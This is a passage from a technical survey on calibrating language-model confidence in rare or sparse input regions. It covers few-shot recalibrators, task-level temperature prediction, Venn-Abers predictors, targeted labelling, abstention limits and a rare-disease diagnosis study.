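Even if the right temperatures exist, a network may not be able to predict them. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) has a different goal, which is to make a small language model's predictions match those of a larger one. Choosing the best temperature for each token in hindsight helped considerably, but networks trained to predict these temperatures did not achieve the same improvement.

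### Few-shot recalibration

A recalibrator can also learn from many tasks how to correct a new one. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, first measured calibration in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU. LLaMA-65B's ECE was lower on all questions combined than in most individual subjects. In one example with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, but the ECE in virology was 3.5 times as high.

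Cancellation between subjects can produce this pattern, but so can sampling noise, because each subject has only about 250 questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their curves for single subjects are jagged because the samples are small. They report the same pattern on XNLI, which has larger samples and covers 15 languages and ten genres. The task in XNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

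Their recalibrator predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those with confidence above each threshold. They trained it as follows:

1. Choose a few subjects at random and mix them in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. Li and colleagues built 20,000 of these mixtures, which they call slices.
2. Draw 20 questions from the slice, without their labels.
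3. Calculate the slice's true precision curve from labelled examples.
4. Train a language model, LLaMA-7B, to read the 20 questions and predict the curve at ten thresholds.

The recalibrator learns its parameters from all the training slices. It then needs only 20 unlabelled questions from a new slice to predict that slice's curve.

The curve can also be converted into corrected probabilities. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.8, with a precision of 85%, and 60 of these have confidence above 0.9, with a precision of 95%. Then 85 of the 100 answers are right, and 57 of the 60. The remaining 28 right answers are among the 40 between the thresholds, so the corrected probability for those 40 is 28/40 = 0.70.

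The asymmetric training loss multiplies the squared error by five when the predicted precision is too high, because relying on wrong answers usually does more harm than withholding right ones. If the questions fit two kinds of slice equally well, one with a precision of 0.8 and the other with 0.9, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is 0.817, compared with 0.85 under an ordinary squared loss.

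The main test was to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers are right. These are the results for PaLM2-Large, a Google model from 2023, on 2,000 new MMLU slices. Recall is the share of correct answers that remain above the threshold.

| Source of the precision curve | Slices that reached 90% | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All training data pooled | 64% | 0.88 |
| Average of the subjects' curves | 78% | 0.84 |
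| The slice's own 20 examples, with labels ("Empirical") | 47% | 0.86 |
| Few-shot recalibrator, without labels | 85% | 0.80 |

The recalibrator did much better than the "Empirical" baseline, even though that baseline used the labels of the 20 examples. A curve estimated from 20 labels is noisy, and a threshold may do well on them by chance. None of the baselines combines the 20 labels with the pooled curve, as partial pooling would.

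Much of the recalibrator's 85% success rate comes from using an asymmetric loss, which favors lower estimates. With a symmetric loss, it succeeded on 68% of slices, only four percentage points more than the pooled curve and fewer than the average of the subjects' curves did. Lowering the pooled curve a little would presumably have raised its success rate too, but reduced its recall somewhat.

The recalibrator's ECE is better evidence that it learned something about individual slices. On MMLU, the recalibrator lowered the average ECE for PaLM2-Large from 0.063 to 0.053, while a single temperature fitted on all subjects left it at 0.063. For LLaMA-65B, the recalibrator lowered the ECE from 0.109 to 0.074, compared with 0.099 for a single temperature.

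The recalibrator did poorly where its training data were sparse. For LLaMA-30B, a less accurate model, it found a threshold with 95% precision in only 52% of slices. The average of the subjects' curves found one in 94%, though with a recall of only 0.09. Li and colleagues suggest that too few training slices reached 95% precision for the recalibrator to learn what such slices look like.

The MMLU slices were new mixtures of subjects that also appeared in training. For a harder test, Li and colleagues held out ten of XNLI's 150 combinations of language and genre. At a target of 90%, the recalibrator succeeded on 74% of slices from these domains and the pooled curve on 63%. The recalibrator's average ECE was barely lower, at 0.049 against 0.052, and it was lower in only 55% of slices.

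### Predicting a temperature for a new task

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a recalibrator that predicts one temperature for each task. A small network converts the language model's features for each prompt into a temperature, and the recalibrator averages these over the task's prompts. Shen and colleagues trained the network to maximise the likelihood of the labels in many tasks, with a weak preference for temperatures near 1. The recalibrator can then predict a new task's temperature from unlabelled prompts.

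On MMLU, they trained on 56 subjects, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They did the same with BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks. The table gives the average ECE on unseen tasks for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and FLAN-T5-XL. For reference, the last column gives the ECE when all of the test task's labels are used.

| Model and data | No recalibration | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature from the task's own labels |
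|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| FLAN-T5, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| LLaMA-2, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| FLAN-T5, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

For LLaMA-2 on MMLU, a single temperature fitted on other subjects achieved 71% of the improvement possible with the subject's own labels, and Thermometer achieved 92%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting overconfidence that the subjects shared. On BIG-bench, predicting a separate temperature for each task gave LLaMA-2 no advantage over a single temperature.

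Thermometer is most useful when labels are few. On MMLU, it took about 30 labels from a subject to fit a temperature that did as well as Thermometer's. With a few labels, one could also shrink the fitted temperature towards Thermometer's prediction.

Performance improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, then more slowly. Averaging over a task's prompts worked slightly better than using a different temperature for each prompt. But averaging requires knowing which prompts belong together, and a rare region may contain only a few.

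### Why unlabelled examples are not enough

A recalibrator cannot determine the right correction for a new region from unlabelled examples alone. Suppose a model always answers with 90% confidence. Its outputs and internal features are the same whether 90% of its answers in the region are right or only 60% are, so a recalibrator that sees no labels from the region must give the same corrected probability in both cases. If it leaves the confidence at 0.90, it may be wrong by 0.30. A corrected probability of 0.75 minimizes the worst-case error, but is wrong by 0.15 in both cases.

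Wang uses this argument in his Theorem 7 to limit how well anyone can estimate the ECE without labels. If the true ECE could be either 0 or δ, any estimate is off by at least δ/2 in one of the two cases. Wang derives a worst-case error of at least 1/2 from a gap of 1 between accuracy and confidence at every confidence level. Such a gap would require an accuracy above 100% unless the confidence is 0, so 1/2 is too high as a general lower bound. The argument still holds for any gap that can occur. Wang also proves that access to the model's weights and training data helps only if it narrows the possible gaps to a family with a few parameters.

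A shared recalibrator is also fitted to labels from other regions, but these don't remove the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that an arbitrary model's accuracy in a new region cannot be determined even from perfect knowledge of the distribution of inputs and labels elsewhere and the distribution of inputs in the new region. Determining it also requires assumptions about how the regions differ that settle how the new labels depend on the inputs.

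Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far a recalibrator's output in a new domain can be from that of the best map for the domain. The bound adds up four terms:

- the recalibrator's average error on the training domains;
- half the distance between the new domain's inputs and those of a mixture of the training domains;
- the error that remains even if one chooses the best single map for both the mixture and the new domain;
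- a term that shrinks as the training domains supply more data.

Unlabelled examples can help estimate the distance and so identify a region that looks unlike the training domains. The third term depends on the labels in the new domain. It can be large even if the distance is 0, because the model may make different errors on inputs that the recalibrator cannot distinguish.

Other methods use no training tasks and instead assume that the model was well calibrated before it became an assistant. Language models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, but become overconfident when developers train them further as assistants. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) therefore uses the original "base" model as a reference for fitting the assistant's temperature without labels. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the assistant's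 answer to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence.

For an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. A temperature fitted on labels reduced the ECE on Natural Questions to 0.046. The base model was a good reference for TriviaQA but a poor one for Natural Questions, and a user without labels could not have known this. The assumption that the base model is a good reference is especially doubtful on rare inputs, because base models also learn from few examples there.

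*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains the model itself on an unlabelled target task and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration. The two-world argument applies to this method too. Success on the tested tasks is evidence that the method's assumptions hold there, but does not guarantee that they hold on other tasks.

### Learning how far to trust a few labels

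A few labels can help distinguish the two worlds. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) uses the labelled examples that people often put in a prompt to explain a task. Its recalibrator, CalibFormer, goes through these examples in order. For each one, it uses the probabilities the language model gave before seeing the label and whether the model's answer was right. It then estimates the probability that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

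CalibFormer's parameters encode a general rule for turning each region's short record of successes and failures into a confidence. Partial pooling uses a similar rule, but it calculates the weight on a region's own labels from a formula, while CalibFormer learns from other tasks how much weight to give them.

Dhar and colleagues trained the recalibrator on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, including medical questions and the detection of toxic comments. For Phi-4-mini-instruct with randomly chosen examples, it reduced the average ECE from 25.7% to 7.2%, while a temperature fitted to the same examples reduced it to 9.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they tested on four of the tasks, the recalibrator reduced the average ECE from 12.2% to 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for the better of two ways to fit a temperature.

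CalibFormer performed worse on new tasks when Dhar and colleagues gave it a numerical representation of each text's content. Its average ECE rose from 5.4% to 8.5%, apparently because it memorised features of its ten training tasks. Recalibrators that rely on recognising the topic may have the same problem, although training on more tasks might reduce it.

CalibFormer also needs labelled examples from the same region as the question. If a region holds 1% of a task's inputs, 20 randomly chosen examples have an 82% chance of including none from it. The examples then show how the model does on common inputs. Dhar and colleagues also tested CalibFormer with the labelled examples most similar to the question, but if the region is sparse, even these may come from outside it.

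### Rare regions, or only unlabelled ones?

The held-out domains in these tests were mostly unlabelled by design, but there is little evidence that they were rare, and some researchers removed the smallest ones. Yu and colleagues set aside 323 domains of landmark photographs for evaluation, then kept only the 44 with at least 300 photographs. Shen and colleagues kept only the 23 BIG-bench data sets, out of more than 200, that were multiple-choice and had over 1,000 training examples. These choices make sense because the ECE is hard to measure in a small domain, but they exclude the cases where a shared recalibrator is most needed.

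Some held-out domains also closely resembled the training domains. On ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues calibrated on the original photographs and on the mildest and most severe corruptions, then tested on the three levels in between. In the XNLI test, each genre was combined with 15 languages and the researchers held out only ten combinations in total, so every held-out genre still appeared in training in some other languages.

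A truly rare region differs in ways that these tests don't cover. The language model was trained on little similar text, so its features may describe the region poorly. Its overconfidence may also be greater than on any training task. If a model is overconfident by 0.10 on common tasks and by 0.30 on a rare one, a recalibrator that subtracts the usual 0.10 leaves it overconfident by 0.20. That is better than no correction, but anyone who treats the result as calibrated will trust the model too much.

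A better test would choose the held-out tasks for their rarity. For example, researchers could train a recalibrator on widely used languages and test it on Tamil and Swahili, with enough labels to measure the remaining error. The test would have to cover several models, because the extra overconfidence that Du and his co-authors found in Tamil varied widely between model families. A correction that suits one family could be much too small for another.

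## Targeted labelling, intervals and abstention

If a model's errors in one region may differ from its errors elsewhere, an evaluator needs labels from that region to measure how well calibrated the model is there. The evaluator can collect these labels deliberately instead of waiting for random sampling to supply them. Until there are enough, the model can output a range instead of a single probability, or abstain.

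### Labelling the region on purpose

Stratified labelling divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and fixes the number of labels to collect in each. Measuring accuracy to within 0.05 in a region with 0.1% of inputs then takes about 246 labels instead of about 246,000.

The overall figures then need reweighting. Suppose an evaluator with 1,000 labels spends 246 on such a region and 754 on everything else, and the model is right 60% of the time in the region and 90% elsewhere. The plain average over the labels is 82.6%, because about a quarter of them come from the region. Weighting each group by its share of inputs gives the correct figure, 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.9 = 90.0%. This figure is slightly less precise than one from 1,000 random labels, with a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.0095.

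Most work on stratified evaluation aims to estimate a model's overall performance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide inputs into strata, favour inputs the model seems likely to get wrong, and weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as 900 random ones. But their method allocates labels to strata in proportion to their size and merges very small strata with others. Under proportional allocation, a region with 0.1% of inputs would get one label in 1,000. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also recommends proportional allocation. Anyone interested in the sparse region has to give it far more than its proportional share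 of labels.

An evaluator can also use the results so far to choose which group to label an example from next. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) keeps a probability distribution for each group's accuracy and draws a value from each. If the aim is to find the least accurate group, the evaluator next labels an example from the group with the lowest draw.

Wang argues that choosing which confidence levels to test saves even more labels. Leaving out constants, his formula implies that estimating the ECE to within 0.05 in a region with an error rate of 0.2 takes about 80 labels instead of 1,600. The real number is probably higher, because the method first requires determining whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. That step alone takes many labels where confidence is close to accuracy.

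### Finding the inputs without biasing the sample

Targeted labelling requires a way to recognise inputs from the region before they are labelled, and a supply of those inputs. If a region contains 0.1% of patients, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year sees about 50 from it annually, so collecting 246 takes about five years. Artificial inputs can add to the supply, but they may be easier than real ones, as machine-translated questions were for the models that Du and his co-authors tested.

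Filters often identify inputs from a sparse region imperfectly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs belong to the region, and a filter finds 70 of them but also flags 1% of the other inputs. Only about one in 15 flagged inputs then belongs to the region, and someone has to discard the rest. The 30 that the filter misses are a worse problem, because they are probably the least typical. If the model is right on 80% of the inputs found and 40% of those missed, its accuracy in the region is 68%, but its accuracy on the labelled sample will be about 80%, however large the sample.

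Selecting examples by how the model performed on them distorts the result even more. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and users report wrong answers five times as often as right ones. Only 44% of the reported answers will be right. An evaluator who knew the factor of five could correct for it by giving each wrong answer a fifth of the weight of a right one. But reporting rates are rarely known, and weighting can't correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected.

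Stopping rules can also cause bias. Suppose an evaluator stops after ten labels if at least nine answers are right, and otherwise labels ten more. The accuracy reported under this rule averages 0.82 for a region with a true accuracy of 0.80, because the evaluator collects no further labels when the first ten happen to give a high score.

### Two probabilities instead of one

With few labels, a single corrected probability looks more certain than it is. Venn-Abers predictors, which *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) introduced, report a pair of probabilities instead. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, describe a fast version that uses a separate calibration set:

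1. Compute the model's score for the new case.
2. Add the case to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the fitted probability for the case. Call it p₀.
3. Do the same with the label 1 to get p₁.
4. Report both.

Isotonic regression assigns each block of neighbouring scores the event frequency within that block. Suppose the new case joins a block of k calibration examples, a of which are events, and neither possible label changes the block's edges. Labelling the case 0 gives p₀ = a/(k + 1), and labelling it 1 gives p₁ = (a + 1)/(k + 1), so the two differ by 1/(k + 1). The last column gives the chance that the interval from p₀ to p₁ contains the true rate, if that rate is 0.8 throughout a block of fixed size.

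| Examples in the block | Events | p₀ | p₁ | Chance of enclosing a true rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.727 | 0.818 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.792 | 0.802 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 3% |

The two values are further apart when data are sparse because one additional label changes a small block's frequency more than a large one's. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the range also widens when isotonic regression overfits.

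But the pair is not a confidence interval for the true rate. With eight events in ten examples, the pair runs from 0.73 to 0.82, while the exact confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as 1/k, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√k, so larger samples make the pair less likely to enclose the true rate. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the pair as an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability, which the last column contradicts.

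Vovk and his co-authors prove that, of the two probabilities, the one fitted with the case's actual label is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a block holds 11 examples, including the new case, and nine are events. If the examples all come independently from the same source, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is an event is 9/11, which is the fitted value. The guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets and does not bound the error for the set actually drawn. Nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one.

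When a decision requires a single number, Vovk and colleagues merge the pair into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which limits the worst-case increase in log loss. In the simple case above, this equals (a + 1)/(k + 2), the Laplace correction for two classes. The merged probability loses the guarantee but works well in practice. With 1,000 calibration examples from an income data set, it had lower log loss than Platt scaling for all six models tested. Plain isotonic regression had infinite log loss for all six, because it assigned probability 0 to some outcomes that occurred.

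### Rare inputs with common scores

Venn-Abers predictors use only the model's score, so the gap between the two probabilities depends on how many calibration examples have similar scores. Suppose 2,000 calibration examples have a score of 0.9, and ten of them come from a sparse region where the model is right 60% of the time. A new input from that region with a score of 0.9 gets two probabilities about 0.0005 apart, both close to 0.9, just like any common input with that score. A narrow gap is therefore no evidence that the model was trained on similar inputs. An ordinary input also gets a wide gap if its score is unusual.

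*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* discusses the same problem for prediction intervals. Intervals that contain the true value in 90% of all cases can contain it in a much smaller share of the cases selected for follow-up, such as the drug candidates with the highest predicted effect. Calibrating on cases that pass the same selection corrects this.

To apply this to a region fixed in advance, a user fits the two isotonic regressions on the region's own calibration examples. The guarantee then holds within the region. But the pair of predictions understates sampling error, so the user also needs the exact or Wilson interval for the region's event frequency. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 20%. If the interval runs from 25% to 60%, the decision to treat is clear. An interval from 10% to 45% includes the threshold, so the case needs more information or another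 judge.

### The ceiling on abstention

A model can abstain by answering only the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to someone else. How far this helps depends on how accurate the model would be if it answered every case. Suppose it would get a share p of the N cases in a region right, but it answers only a share c of them. Even if it keeps all pN correct answers, its accuracy on the cN answered cases is at most p/c. To reach an accuracy of τ, it can therefore answer at most a share p/τ of the cases.

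If 5% of a model's answers are correct and the target accuracy is 50%, the model can answer at most 10% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it has 50 correct answers, so it can include at most 50 wrong ones. Recalibration can't raise this limit because it changes only the model's confidence in its answers.

A high ceiling is no guarantee of success, as Ravikumar's failed attempt to filter out invented products by confidence shows.

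### A test on rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026) tested abstention in language models diagnosing patients. The researchers drew 2,000 cases from 10,374 published patient records, each of which lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than ten people per million. Each model received the findings, named up to five diseases in order, and stated its confidence in each.

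The researchers also tested a retriever, a program that compares the findings with stored profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7% to 41% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36% to 47% | 3.6% to 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
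| Retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models' accuracy is nine to 25 times lower on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones, but a few well-known diseases exaggerate this difference. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, accuracy is two to six times lower on ultra-rare diseases.

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest of the small models, the ECE rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Its accuracy was 41% and 4% respectively, which implies an average confidence of around 80% in both groups. Grouping patients by their true diagnosis exaggerates the increase in ECE, as it did for the rare classes in ImageNet-LT. But the model was also badly overconfident on less rare diseases, so the grouping cannot explain all of the miscalibration.

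The likelihood that the model assigned to its own words was a misleading signal for abstention on ultra-rare diseases. A right answer had a higher average likelihood than a wrong one only 36% of the time, compared with 79% on less rare diseases, so a rule that kept the likeliest answers would have favoured wrong ones.

The model's stated confidence, by contrast, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time on ultra-rare diseases. But only 4.3% of its answers were right, so even perfect ranking would give at most 43% accuracy on a tenth of the cases. None of the eight small models had enough right answers to reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases. At 50% accuracy, they could answer at most between about 1.5% and 9% of ultra-rare cases, depending on the model. The ceiling is higher if an answer counts as right when the correct disease is anywhere among the five named, and only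 four of the eight models are then ruled out from reaching 50% on a tenth of the cases.

### Consulting a retriever first

Raising the ceiling requires better answers. The researchers combined the retriever with four of the small models. The system kept the language model's diagnosis if it was among the retriever's top five, and otherwise gave the retriever's first choice. It answered only the 10% of ultra-rare cases in which the retriever's best candidate was furthest ahead of the second. Between 74% and 81% of these answers were right, compared with 2% to 18% when cases were selected by the language models' own confidence. The retriever alone did as well as the combination.

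The lead over the second candidate matters because the retriever's raw score rises with the number of findings on record, so a patient with a long record gets high scores for many diseases. Subtracting the second score from the first removes the part that both candidates share. Selecting by the raw score gave 46% accuracy on the top tenth of cases, and selecting by the lead gave 81%.

Three DeepSeek configurations, which were right on 16% to 22% of ultra-rare cases, gained little. At 10% coverage, the retriever's signal beat their own confidence by an average of only two percentage points.

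The accuracy of 74% to 81% may not carry over to a clinic, for several reasons:

- Many disease profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. The main results exclude findings that only the patient's own publication supports. A stricter exclusion cut the retriever's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases to 5.2%, and its accuracy on the selected tenth to 12.3%. That exclusion probably removes genuine knowledge too, since the retriever got 23% right on 243 ultra-rare patients from three independent collections, though the figure ranged from 0% to 54% between them.
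- A clinic doesn't know which patients have an ultra-rare disease. A single threshold for all 2,000 patients gave 71% accuracy on the tenth it answered, with an interval from 59% to 80%.
- Records in a clinic may be less complete. Removing the most informative 30% of findings lowered the retriever's accuracy on the selected tenth from 83% to 62%. Among 217 patients with only one or two findings, the system never selected any.

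Certifying 80% accuracy on a tenth of ultra-rare cases would take about 26,600 such cases. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if new patients had the same mix of diseases. When the researchers chose thresholds on some diseases and tested them on others, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in 11% to 44% of trials.

Abstaining can also do harm. *One Score, Two Decisions* cites a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model's output was withheld than when they had no model at all, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

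### What a checkable report contains

Readers can check a claim about calibration in a sparse region only if they know how many labels support it. "Overconfident by 0.30" could be based on ten examples or 1,000. A report on Tamil legal questions might state that 148 of 246 answers were right (Wilson interval 0.54 to 0.66) and that the average confidence was 0.90. If it claims calibration at each confidence level, it needs the same figures for each level.

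The number of independent examples also matters. The 939 ultra-rare cases came from 207 diseases, and predictions for patients with the same disease tend to be right or wrong together. The researchers estimate that the cases provide only as much information as about 270 to 320 independent ones.

Readers also need a rule defining the region that is precise enough to apply to a new input before its outcome is known. A region defined by true diagnosis doesn't meet this requirement, though it can still show which patients the errors affect. The report should say how the examples were found, which ones the search could have missed, and what weights produced any overall figure. If the model abstains, the report should also give the share of the region's cases that the model answered and explain how tied scores were handled. With Exomiser, a diagnostic tool in clinical use, the highest-scoring tenth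 of ultra-rare cases fell entirely within a block of 228 tied cases, so accuracy for that tenth could be anything from 0% to 4.3%, depending on how the ties were broken.

Finally, researchers have to report whether they fixed the region, the threshold and any other settings before anyone saw the errors. The rare-disease researchers disclose, for example, that one variant of their retriever score reached 80.3% accuracy only with a temperature chosen afterwards, and that accuracy was as low as 34.9% at other temperatures. Choosing a region afterwards can also mislead. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally accurate regions, the 33 that looked badly overconfident by chance would average eight right answers on ten new labels. Someone who finds a region by searching for errors should therefore report how many regions they searched and measure the gap again on labels not used in the search.
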